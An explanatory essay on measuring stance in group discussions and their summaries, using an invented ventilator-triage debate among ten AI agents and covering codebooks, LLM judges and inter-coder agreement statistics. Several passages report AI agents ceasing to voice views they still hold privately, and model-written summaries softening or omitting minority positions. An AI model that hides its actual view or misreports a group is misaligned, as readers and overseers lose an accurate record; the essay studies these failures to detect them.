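# Measuring stance on value questions in group discussions and their summaries

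## What is measured, from a participant's view to a group's summary

Stance measurement identifies which position a person or an AI system takes on a proposition, usually from what they have written. Political scientists use it to find out whether a speech or a post supports a candidate or a policy. A value question is a question about what is right, fair or worth pursuing that facts alone do not settle. When a group discusses such a question and someone then writes a summary or joint statement for the whole group, there is more to measure. To judge whether that text is fair to the group, one has to know who held which position at the start, what each participant then said, and which positions a reader can still recognise in the text.

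In an invented example, ten AI agents, each a separately run language model, exchange messages about whether younger patients should get priority when a hospital has too few ventilators. Seven support priority, and three oppose it because they believe a life's worth does not depend on age. After three rounds, another model writes a short summary for the hospital's ethics committee. The opponents hold the minority position, meaning one with fewer holders than the leading position.

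People disagree on this question. In the survey behind *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents on average gave more ventilators to patients under 40 and fewer to patients of 60 or over. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021) report on 22 members of the British public who discussed triage in four online workshops in August and September 2020. These participants, by contrast, rejected two explicitly age-based principles from the outset, and most agreed that "a life is a life".

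The target is the exact proposition towards which someone scores a text. In the example, it is "younger patients should get priority for ventilators when there are too few". A stance is the text's position on the target, which can be support, opposition, or neither. This is close to standard usage. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) describes a task of labelling a text as Favor, Against or Neither towards a given target. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, and stance detection as finding the position that a human reader who knows the context would infer from a text. The position inferred from a person's text may differ from the answer that person would give.

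### Three stages, three measurements

Suppose Agent 8 is one of the opponents. Before the discussion, the experimenter asks it privately, and it answers that it opposes priority. That answer is the evidence for the view held. For an AI agent, "view" is shorthand for the answer it gives when no other agent will see it, and implies nothing about an inner life. During the discussion, Agent 8 produces utterances, one message per turn. Its first reads: "I oppose this. A patient of seventy has a life worth exactly as much as a patient of twenty." The group output comes last. It is the text issued in the name of the whole group, and here it reads: "The group supports priority for younger patients."

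The committee cannot tell from the summary alone at which stage Agent 8's opposition was lost. Agent 8 may have changed its position, in which case it would now answer in favour if asked again in private. The summary is then correct about the agent's final position, but the committee never learns that the group began divided. Alternatively, Agent 8 may still answer "oppose" in private but have stopped writing so in front of the others. The opposition was then lost during the discussion, and a summariser working from the final round could not have recovered it. Or Agent 8 may have repeated its objection in every round and the summariser left it out.

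The remedy depends on which of these happened. If Agent 8 was persuaded by good arguments, nothing needs fixing, though the summary could perhaps mention the initial split. If it fell silent, the organiser should consider changing the rules of the discussion, for example by collecting written positions before participants see each other's. Rewriting the summariser's instructions helps only if the summariser left out an objection that still stood.

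Someone who skips a stage will therefore blame the wrong step. Comparing only the first private answers with the summary shows the same loss in all three histories. Comparing only the last round with the summary can produce a perfect score for a summary that omits the minority view, because the summariser faithfully reported a discussion in which the opponents had already gone quiet.

The stance a person expresses in public text can differ from the view they report in a survey. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 1,129 people, using their survey answers on four targets (Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines) and 1,372 of their tweets, which five of the authors labelled for stance. People who were neutral in the survey almost never had tweets labelled neutral.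 Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the users whose tweets the annotators labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey.

Timing explains some of that gap, since many people tweeted months after they took the survey, and some who had resisted a vaccine later tweeted about getting one. But two survey answers from the same person agreed substantially more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, whatever the time between them. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a survey measures an attitude that a researcher asks for and the respondent reports, while annotating tweets measures an attitude that the author chooses to express and an annotator perceives. The percentages will not carry over to the ventilator case, because Twitter users choose when to speak and agents in a discussion usually have to speak every round, but the view and the utterance still need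 to be measured separately.

Experimenters can assign AI agents a starting stance, which they can't do with people, so they know that stance more reliably. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a prior stance of yes or no and a share of the relevant facts. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and after each round a language model inferred each agent's stance from its output. These later measurements, however, only capture what an agent writes in the discussion. An agent that started at "no" and writes "yes" in round three is counted as having changed its stance, even if it would still answer "no" when asked alone.

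### What can happen to the minority position

Suppose now that all three opponents held their position to the end and said so. The summariser can still treat it in several ways.

| Fate of the position | Invented sentence in the summary | What the committee can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | "Three of ten opposed, holding that age does not change a life's worth." | The position, the reason and the number of holders |
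| Softened | "Some raised concerns about fairness." | That somebody was uneasy |
| Dissolved into a general remark | "Any policy should be applied sensitively." | Nothing about any opposition |
| Explicitly rejected | "The group considered the view that age does not change a life's worth, and did not adopt it." | The position, the reason and the group's decision, without the number |
| Silently omitted | "The group recommends priority for younger patients." | Nothing |

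In the softened version, "some" could mean one agent or six, and a firm supporter of priority can also have concerns about fairness, so the committee would not guess that three agents wanted the policy dropped. The general remark, "any policy should be applied sensitively", no longer even identifies the target. A useful test is whether a supporter of priority could agree with a sentence without conceding anything. All seven agents could agree with the general remark, so it cannot convey the opponents' stance.

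Real summaries combine these outcomes. A text may state the minority position in full and reject it in the next sentence, or give the reason for the position but not how many people held it. The article by Kuylen and colleagues shows how a position can lose detail in a shorter text. According to its findings section, a few participants continued to favour an egalitarian approach, which treats patients equally whatever their age, and one participant thought that patients with a lower quality of life should come first. The abstract reflects the egalitarian view only as a general concern for equality within a "considered, multifaceted consensus", and it omits the lone participant's view. The abstract does state that the group reached no unified recommendation of one principle, and no abstract can include every dissent. Still, someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that a few people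 continued to favour equal treatment.

Summaries can also soften a view that many people share. In October 2025 the Canadian government ran a 30-day consultation on AI strategy and used several language models to analyse 64,600 public responses and 32 papers from an expert committee. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official report with the experts' papers and judged that it consistently softened their advice. The experts argued that Canada's weakness lies in execution (commercialisation, adoption, infrastructure) and not in research, but the official report presented every policy area as an equal priority. This is one critic's reading and not a controlled comparison, since he relied partly on AI-generated summaries of his own. More plainly, the report gives no numbers. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that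 the government wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent without making clear who held that belief, or how many did.

### Why rejection is better than silence

Explicit rejection leaves the three opponents in a stronger position than omission does, even though it looks harsher. Committee members who read that the group considered a view and did not adopt it know that the view existed, and can ask who held it and why the others rejected it. The opponents can also dispute the sentence, for instance if the summariser has rejected a caricature ("the view that age never matters in medicine") that none of them held.

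When a summary silently omits a view, it contains no sentence to dispute. The committee cannot tell whether three of ten participants objected or none did, and only someone with access to the transcript can find out. In the Canadian case, the government published the experts' papers, so Geist could compare them with the official summary, but it did not publish the public's responses, so no outsider can check those. A respondent who finds their own opinion missing cannot know whether they were alone in holding it or one of thousands.

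Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* describes summarizing as compression, in which whoever condenses many contributions into one text decides what becomes visible and what disappears. The essay argues that AI-assisted summaries should be traceable to the underlying evidence and that the people they represent should be able to contest them. Scorers therefore need separate labels for "the group did not adopt the view" and "the summary does not mention the view". Recording both as "minority position not in the final recommendation" loses the difference that matters most to the people who lost the argument.

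### Who assigns the labels, and how they err

A coder is a person who labels texts using a set of written rules called a codebook. Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, coded transcripts of a public deliberation in Quebec and Ontario this way. Three researchers coded a sample independently and met to agree on a set of codes. Two coders then labelled another sample and settled their differences with the principal investigator. This work is slow, and many organisations now use an LLM judge for some of it, which is a large language model prompted to label or score texts in place of a coder.

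One such system is Consult, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for government consultations. A language model labels each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record of how the tool works, reports that these labels matched a senior policy adviser's about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two human labellers' did.

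A single figure of that kind can mislead about a minority position. If 100 responses on the ventilator question include 70 in support and 30 opposed, a scorer could label every supporter correctly but label 15 of the opponents as supporters. It would be right 85% of the time even though it mislabels half of the opponents.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a scorer catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. If "opposed" counts as a case, the imaginary scorer has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%. Calculating either one requires a reference standard, normally a set of texts that humans have also labelled.

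Errors in the other direction inflate the count. Suppose an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% checks 100 summaries for silent omission, and 20 of them omit the minority position. It will flag about 18 of those 20, plus about 24 of the other 80, and so report 42 omissions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on how common the measured outcome is. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. Scorer errors may therefore account for part of a reported loss of minority views, or hide a real loss when the reported one is low.

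### Who needs the measurement

Organisers of public consultations need to measure stance because they increasingly rely on software to read responses. According to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the UK runs around 500 public consultations a year, and analysing one manually can cost up to £100,000. The department is testing one such tool, Consult, on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

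After labelling agreement and disagreement, the tool sorts responses into topics and deliberately gives them names that don't imply a stance. A neutral topic such as "fairness between age groups" would therefore collect messages from both sides of the ventilator debate, and a report built on topics alone would show that people care about fairness but not which side they take. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers' corrections to the tool's themes made a negligible difference to the ranking of themes. This is reassuring about the main themes but is weak evidence about rare ones, since a theme that three people in a hundred raise can vanish without changing the top of the ranking.

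The UK's Department for Transport has a similar tool, which assigns a theme to a response only when a majority of several language models agree. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Demographic minorities don't always hold minority positions, but when they do, scorer error will most affect the views that are most easily lost from a summary.

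Citizens' assemblies and online discussion platforms have the same need. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that language models could condense thousands of contributions into an overview, and they call preserving minority perspectives in that step a "non-trivial demand". *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) finds that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority stances. It defines a summary's representativeness as how well it captures one participant's opinion, and has people judge summaries against opinions they wrote themselves.

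People who build systems in which several AI agents discuss a problem and report an answer also have reason to measure stance, because they often take agreement among the agents as a sign that the discussion worked. Wan and colleagues object that agents can converge because they have weighed all the evidence or because they have discarded the facts and minority considerations that made the question hard. The final answer may be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of each agent's starting position and what happened to it in every round.

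## Defining the question, the unit and the labels

Stance codebooks often start from *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016), a competition for language-processing systems. The organisers defined stance detection as determining from a text whether its author is in favour of, against or neutral towards a target, which could be a person, a policy or a movement. They collected 4,870 English tweets on six targets, had at least eight people label each one, and asked competing teams to predict the labels.

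A tweet has one author and usually makes one point. In a discussion, participants return to the question several times, repeat each other's views and give reasons, so a codebook for discussions must include rules that the 2016 annotators did not need.

### Choosing the target

The same text can receive opposite stance labels for different targets. Mohammad and colleagues describe a tweet defending the rights of pregnant women, which is in favour of "legalization of abortion" but against the "pro-life movement". This reversal is a minor problem because the two targets are roughly opposites and an analyst can swap the labels, but an overly broad target is a more serious one.

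Suppose one of the ten agents in the ventilator discussion writes, "The oldest patients should come first, because they are the least likely to survive without a ventilator." This statement supports the target "age-based priority" but opposes the target "priority for the young when ventilators are scarce". A coder using the first, broader target would count this agent alongside the seven who want the opposite policy, so the tally would overstate how much the group agrees.

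The target should therefore be a full sentence that a participant could accept or reject. Even the sentence used for the ventilator discussion doesn't define "priority". Some participants may take it to mean that age should decide every case, and others that age should only break ties between patients with equal chances of survival, so the codebook has to specify whether a tie-break counts as priority. The wording should stay the same for the private questions, the discussion and the summary. Otherwise, a label may change only because the question changed.

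Coders also need to know when they may infer a stance. About 65% of the abortion tweets in the 2016 data did not name the issue, yet annotators could work out a stance. A companion paper, *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), found that about 27% of the tweets labelled "against" expressed an opinion about something other than the target. One tweet called Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, which implies opposition to Donald Trump. Similarly, an agent that says "use a lottery" opposes priority for the young without mentioning it. A workable rule is to allow such an inference only when the two policies cannot both be carried out.

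"The hospital should have bought more ventilators years ago" is critical, but it doesn't address who should get the existing ones. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), which studies comments on fact-checking notes on the Chinese platform Weibo, deals with similar comments by labelling only the stance towards the note. Coders therefore label a comment that attacks only the original post "neutral/other". The researchers include these comments in the total when they calculate the share of each stance.

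Tone is a poor substitute for stance. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), sounds negative but supports the policy. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko tested how well tone predicts stance by collecting a second set of labels for whether each tweet used positive or negative language. A program given the tone of every tweet and the best rule for turning tone into stance on each target would have scored 53 out of 100, averaged over the targets, against 40 for always guessing the most common stance.

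### Choosing the unit

The unit is the stretch of text that gets one label. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses data in which annotators worked sentence by sentence and highlighted the shortest passage that expressed a value. This is precise, but a sentence can mislead when read without the rest of the argument. If an agent writes "Younger patients have more years ahead of them. That does not make their lives worth more", the first sentence alone looks like support for favoring younger patients.

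A whole turn avoids that problem, but coders often need the preceding turns too, because the stance of "I agree with Agent 3" depends on what Agent 3 said. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of ten AI agents discussing factual questions and had an LLM judge label one utterance at a time, with the previous five turns as context. For *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on Truth Social, annotators could use only the comment and the post it answers. More context makes short replies easier to understand, but it also makes it easier to credit a speaker with someone else's view.

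To report that three of ten participants opposed the policy, we need one label per participant, and so a rule for combining each participant's turns. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) handles a similar problem, reasoning written in several steps, by taking the most frequent stance and breaking ties in favour of the most recent one. If Agent 8 opposes priority in rounds one and two and supports it in round three, this rule labels Agent 8 as opposed, and the change is lost. Using only the last turn would change the label to support but lose the earlier opposition.

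I would be reluctant to choose between them in advance.

An analyst who wants to be able to apply either rule later has to keep the label of every turn, because those labels can't be recovered from one combined label. The summary needs a smaller unit, the sentence or even the clause, because a single sentence may report two opposing positions.

### Why "neutral" is not one label

The simplest label set is support, neutral and oppose, but "neutral" can group very different responses, and papers define it differently. The prompt printed in *MoPrO-SD* (2026) uses it for tweets that take no side, ask a question, or signal indifference or uncertainty, while *TruthStance* uses it for vague, irrelevant, off-topic and promotional replies.

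The 2016 annotators had separate options for "neutral" and "no clue". Fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral, so the organisers merged the two options into "neither", while warning that a lack of evidence for either side does not make an author neutral. The merger lost little information for tweets, but balanced and undecided answers are likely to be more common in a discussion where everyone has to address the question, and the two mean different things.

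Suppose an opponent of priority for the young makes one of these statements in the last round:

| What the agent does | Invented utterance | What a "neutral" label would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | "Both sides have a strong case, and I put neither first." | A considered middle position |
| Is undecided | "I no longer know whether age should count." | Doubt that further argument might settle |
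| Supports on a condition | "I accept priority for the young, but only between patients with equal chances." | Support for a narrower policy |
| Avoids the question | "We should also check the oxygen supply." | That its opposition may be unchanged |
| Refuses | "I can't take a position on who should be treated." | That it declined to answer |

A single middle label would produce the same tally in all five cases. But a summariser should report the condition in the third case, and the fourth gives no reason to think the agent has changed its mind.

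Refusals can be frequent enough to distort a comparison. In *MillStone* (2025), a test of how language models respond to arguments on controversial issues, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a stance in up to 83.3% of its responses on a single issue. The other models' average refusal rate was 0.2%. If refusals and balanced answers had shared a label, Claude Opus 4 would have looked unusually balanced.

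An ordinal scale, whose points run in order from one side to the other, keeps more detail. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) labelled texts written by language models from 1 ("only pro") to 5 ("only con"), with refusal as a separate class. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) uses the same scheme for Swedish election issues. Points 2 and 4 are for texts that overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other. Point 3 still combines neutral and ambivalent texts.

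This scale measures how one-sided a text is, not how firmly it commits. "I firmly oppose this, although younger patients do lose more years" would be a 4, while the half-hearted "I suppose I'd rather not" would be a 5. The finer distinctions are harder to apply consistently. Röttger and colleagues report that most of their automatic classifier's errors were between "only" and "mostly", and almost none were between opposite sides. It therefore makes sense to record direction and strength in separate columns, so that disagreement about strength does not affect the count of who was on which side.

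Huang and colleagues use labels that separate hedging from silence. Their judge decides whether an utterance endorses a false claim, rejects it, hedges on it, ignores it, or had no real opportunity to respond. In discussions where three agents kept pushing a false answer, about 37% of the turns by other agents that gave that answer in private ignored the claim, and 21% hedged on it. A "neutral" label would have combined agents that avoided the subject with agents that engaged with it. These were factual questions, so the proportions may differ for value questions.

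However, their "hedge" label doesn't show which way a speaker leans, so "I lean towards priority, with reservations" and "I lean against it, with reservations" would both count as hedges. A codebook for value questions can solve this by using support, oppose, balanced, undecided, no stance and refusal as the main labels, and noting hedges and conditions separately.

Coders who are unsure which label fits should record that doubt separately, not label the speaker "undecided". In *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset on rumours, annotators rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 5 and must add a second choice if they give 3 or less. Recording doubt separately matters most around the middle of the scale. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), an Arabic stance dataset, reports that most disagreements between annotators involved the neutral labels, largely because they differed on whether a tweet was clear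 enough to count as taking a side.

### Whose view it is

The 2016 instructions let annotators label a tweet as supportive if it only repeated someone else's favourable stance and gave no other clue to the author's own. On Twitter this is a reasonable guess, since people often repost what they agree with. In a discussion the same guess produces errors. For example, a supporter of priority may say, "Agent 8 believes that a life's worth does not depend on age, and we should answer that." A coder who followed the 2016 rule could record this speaker as a fourth opponent.

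The Weibo codebook avoids the equivalent mistake by counting a comment as toxic only if the commenter personally uses hostile language, not if they report someone else's abuse. Stance coders can apply the same principle by recording the position and its holder in separate fields, so that Agent 8's view is attributed to Agent 8 no matter who mentions it.

The holder field is even more important for the summary, where almost every position is reported. The sentence "Three agents opposed priority, but the group recommends it" contains both the opponents' stance and the group's. A coder who can give the whole sentence only one label will probably choose support, and in the data, the summary will then appear to have left the opponents out.

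### The value given as a reason

A stance on a policy also differs from the value someone gives as a reason for it. An opponent of giving the young priority might say that every life has equal worth, while a supporter might say that everyone deserves an equal chance to grow old. Both appeal to fairness for all people but reach opposite conclusions.

Researchers often classify such reasons with the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, describe its ten basic values, which fall into four groups:

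- **Openness to change:** self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power.
- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism, which is concern for all people and nature.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values express compatible motives and opposite values express competing ones. Both reasons in the ventilator example fit universalism best.

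Rakshit and colleagues built an LLM judge called ValueJudge to find these values in advice written by language models. It works in two steps, much like the earlier *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), which separates whether a value is relevant from the stance towards it. In ValueJudge's first step, GPT-4.1-mini lists the values clearly present. In the second, GPT-4.1 scores each one +1 if the final recommendation favours acting on the value, −1 if it favours acting against it, and 0 if the text discusses the value without favouring either. ValueJudge marks values that the first step did not find as absent rather than 0.

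Two human annotators agreed well on this scheme. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.75 for detecting values and 0.81 for stance. The stance figure counts "absent" as a label, so it partly measures detection again. Agreement between ValueJudge and humans was lower, at about 0.62 on 240 examples. The paper's appendix instead reports 0.81 for detection and 160 texts in the test of the judge, so these numbers are best read as approximate.

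ValueJudge would need changes before it could check a summary for minority views. Its prompt counts a value as present only if removing it would change the final recommendation. For example, a summary might recommend priority for the young and add that three agents objected because all lives have equal worth. Deleting the objection would not change the recommendation, so a judge that follows the prompt should not count equal worth as present, even though the summary states it. Some of the paper's metrics also treat "absent" as 0, so they don't distinguish omitting a value from discussing it neutrally.

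Errors in the value labels can also affect this example. Chetvergov and colleagues asked 20 language models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases and benevolence for universalism in 2.9%. They note that the first error can make a demand for equal access look like a story about charitable care. Their prompt didn't define the values, whereas ValueJudge's definitions explain how the two differ, so the error may be rarer there. A value label also cannot replace a stance label, because supporters and opponents of priority could both receive +1 for universalism.

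### One score for each position

Comparing a summary's score with the average of the participants' scores can be misleading. Suppose coders use a scale from −3 for firm opposition to +3 for firm support. The seven supporters each score +2 and the three opponents each score −3, so the average is (7 × 2 − 3 × 3) ÷ 10 = +0.5, which matches no participant's score.

Suppose the summary reads, "The group saw some merit in considering age, among other factors." One coder scores it 0 and another +1, so its average is +0.5, the same as the group's. But the summary states neither of the views held in the group. It would fit a group in which five agents were mildly in favour and five had no preference, which also averages +0.5.

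Scoring each position separately exposes the problem. Here the numbers show only how strongly the text states a position, from 1 to 3:

| Text | Younger patients should get priority | Age does not change a life's worth, so they should not |
|---|---|---|
| The discussion | 2, from seven agents | 3, from three agents |
| "The group saw some merit in considering age, among other factors." | 1 | Not stated |
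| "Seven agents favoured priority. Three firmly opposed it, because age does not change a life's worth." | 2 | 3 |

*B-CARE* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual texts. Its prompt has a language model rate the evidence for "favor", "against" and "none" separately, each from 0 to 3, without choosing an overall label. That prompt concerns the author's own stance, so a version for summaries would need to have the model identify which positions the text attributes to participants.

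Two columns are enough only if everyone on each side holds the same position. The agent that wanted the oldest patients to come first also opposes priority for the young, but a sentence about the equal worth of all lives does not represent its view. That view needs its own column, even if no other agent shares it.

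## How well human coders agree

Researchers usually judge summaries and automatic scorers against human labels, so they need to check the labels first. The standard check is to have two or more coders label the same texts independently and count how often they agree. When agreement is low, the number of dissenting utterances depends on who labeled them. Coders can also make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

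Suppose the ventilator discussion has run long enough for the three opponents to have mostly gone quiet. Two coders read 100 utterances and mark each one "dissent" if it opposes priority for younger patients, and "no dissent" otherwise:

| | Coder B: dissent | Coder B: no dissent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: dissent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A: no dissent | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

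### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of utterances that both coders labeled the same way, here (90 + 2) ÷ 100, or 92%. It is easy to understand, but a coder can score high on it without paying attention. Someone who marked all 100 utterances "no dissent" without reading them would agree with coder A on 94, compared with 92 for coder B.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

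kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each coder kept their own rate of marking dissent but assigned the labels at random. If the two rates are a and b, the coders would agree on a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) of the utterances. Both coders marked 6% as dissent, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

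Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the utterances. For this table it also comes to about 0.29. Its advantage is that it can handle missing labels and ordered scales, as noted in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns. On a scale from oppose through neutral to support, an analyst can count a disagreement between "oppose" and "support" as worse than one between "neutral" and "support".

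The fourth measure, AC1, comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the premise that coders guess on only some of the items and know the answer on the rest. When at least one coder guesses between two labels, the two will agree about half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the labels, on the reasoning that pure guessing would produce an even split. If m is the average share marked as dissent, the estimated rate of guessing is 4 × m × (1 − m), and half of that is the chance agreement:

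AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), with chance agreement = 2 × m × (1 − m)

Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the formula for more than two labels, in which chance agreement is the sum of p × (1 − p) across all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where p is each label's share.

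### Why the coefficients part when dissent is rare

Kappa and AC1 differ by more than 0.6 on the same 100 utterances because they weigh agreement on "no dissent" differently. Kappa assumes that two coders who each use that label 94% of the time would usually agree on it by chance, so their 90 shared labels add almost nothing to the score. AC1 treats such lopsided labels as a sign that the coders rarely guessed, so it counts the 90 almost in full.

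Many researchers regard kappa's behaviour as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the paradox tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of the cases, and recommends AC1 above that level. The ventilator group's opening split of seven to three already exceeds that level. The gap between the two measures can be just as wide in real studies. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, two coders each labelled 1,482 posts on ten yes-or-no codes, several of them rare. On average they agreed on 94.9% of posts, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of about 0.51. The study used AC1 as its main measure.

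However, AC1 can be high even when coders disagree about which utterances express a minority view, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for such views. The table below compares the worked example with two others in which the coders also agree on 92 of 100 utterances.

| | Both mark dissent | Both mark no dissent | They split | Kappa | AC1 | Dissent-specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
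| Worked example | 2 | 90 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| The coders never find the same dissent | 0 | 92 | 8 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Dissent makes up half the labels | 46 | 46 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

(In both rows with rare dissent, the coders disagree on eight utterances, and each coder labels four of them as dissent.) Kappa and AC1 are identical when the labels are balanced. When dissent is rare, AC1 stays at 0.91 even if the coders don't agree on any dissenting utterance.

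Gwet's own illustration of the paradox has the same feature. Two raters sort 125 cases, agree that 118 are positive, and disagree on the other seven. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests for raters who agree so often. His AC1 is 0.94. But one rater called two cases negative and the other called five different cases negative, so they never agreed on a negative case. If the negative cases were the dissenting utterances, −0.03 would be more useful than 0.94.

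A simulation in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied the amount of disagreement and the ratio of common to rare labels, from 1:1 to 50:1. Beyond 10:1, AC1 no longer responded to how much the raters disagreed, and the paper warns against using it as the sole measure under such imbalance. The worked example, at 94 to 6, exceeds that ratio. AC1 also assumes that a coder who guesses is equally likely to choose either label, which Gwet concedes may not always hold. A coder who can't tell whether a vague remark is an objection will probably leave it as "no dissent", so guesses collect on the common label and look like confident agreement.

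Dissent-specific agreement avoids the argument about chance. It is twice the number of utterances both coders marked as dissent, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked: 2 × 2 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.33. If one coder marked an utterance as dissent, the probability that the other did too is one in three. The equivalent figure for "no dissent" is 0.96. Medical researchers already report both figures. *Inappropriate Prescriptions in Older People*, which tests a checklist for unsuitable medicines, gives agreement on positive and negative cases separately because the two can have different consequences for patients. The consequences also differ for a minority view. A summariser can't misrepresent an objection in an utterance that contains none, so near-perfect agreement on those utterances is of little use to the three opponents.

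Kappa can be zero even when two annotators agree on nearly every item. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media posts, kappa fell to exactly zero in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement whatever the other annotator does. The paper attributes the zero to lopsided data, which is fair if both annotators were right that nearly every item belonged in one class. But a coder who never marks dissent has given no evidence of being able to recognise it. Although the zero alone can't distinguish these cases, the counts in the two-by-two table can, and they take up little space in a report.

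Verbal grades make the coefficients even harder to interpret. Landis and Koch proposed a scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On that scale, the two coders' agreement on the ventilator discussion is fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the scale shouldn't be applied to AC1, because kappa and AC1 values can't be compared.

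### Agreement on real deliberation

In 2021, participants from 38 American colleges and universities met online in small groups to discuss proposals such as electing the president by national popular vote and giving every adult $1,000 a month. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to label 6,232 statements from these discussions as opposing, neutral towards or supporting the proposal, then related the labels to changes in opinion. To check the labels, they had four graduate students independently label 40 randomly chosen statements, five for each proposal.

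All four students gave the same label to 15 of the 40 statements (37.5%), and at least three agreed on 26. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.558 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.397. Alpha was higher because it took the order of the labels into account, and most disagreements were between "neutral" and one side, with few between support and opposition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 40 statements, and the 95% confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.370 to 0.706.

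The researchers conclude that attributing a stance to a single statement is "inherently subjective". But some of the disagreement may come from the labels, because the middle label covered neutral, unclear and mixed statements.

Moderate agreement between coders is tolerable when the labels are averaged over all statements on a proposal in a group, because many of the errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't help an analyst who wants to know whether a particular agent, such as Agent 8, ever objected, because the agent may have objected only once and the answer would then depend on a single label.

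The researchers tested the model on the same 40 statements. They set one student aside, took the mean label of the other three, and recorded whether the model or the student was closer to that mean. Repeating this for every student and statement gave 160 comparisons. The model was closer in 36, the student was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. The researchers report that the model "matched or exceeded" the student in 150 of the 160 comparisons, or 94%.

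Ties account for most of the 94% of comparisons in which the model matched or exceeded a student. A tie means that the model and the student gave the same label, or gave opposite labels when the others averaged exactly neutral. Counted the same way, the students matched or exceeded the model in 124 of 160 comparisons, or 77.5%. Without the ties, the model won 36 of 46, or 78%, which is still a clear lead but much lower than 94%. The 160 comparisons also use each of the model's 40 labels four times, so they aren't independent. Goyal and colleagues therefore also report a count by statement, in which the model did better on 21 statements and the students on four, with 15 ties.

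The design also works against minority views, because the target is whatever the other three raters thought. A student who alone noticed a veiled objection would lose the comparison. This kind of test can show that a model labels like a typical reader, but not whether it catches what typical readers miss. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise the related worry that when human raters are very uncertain, a model's correlation with their judgments can look better than it is.

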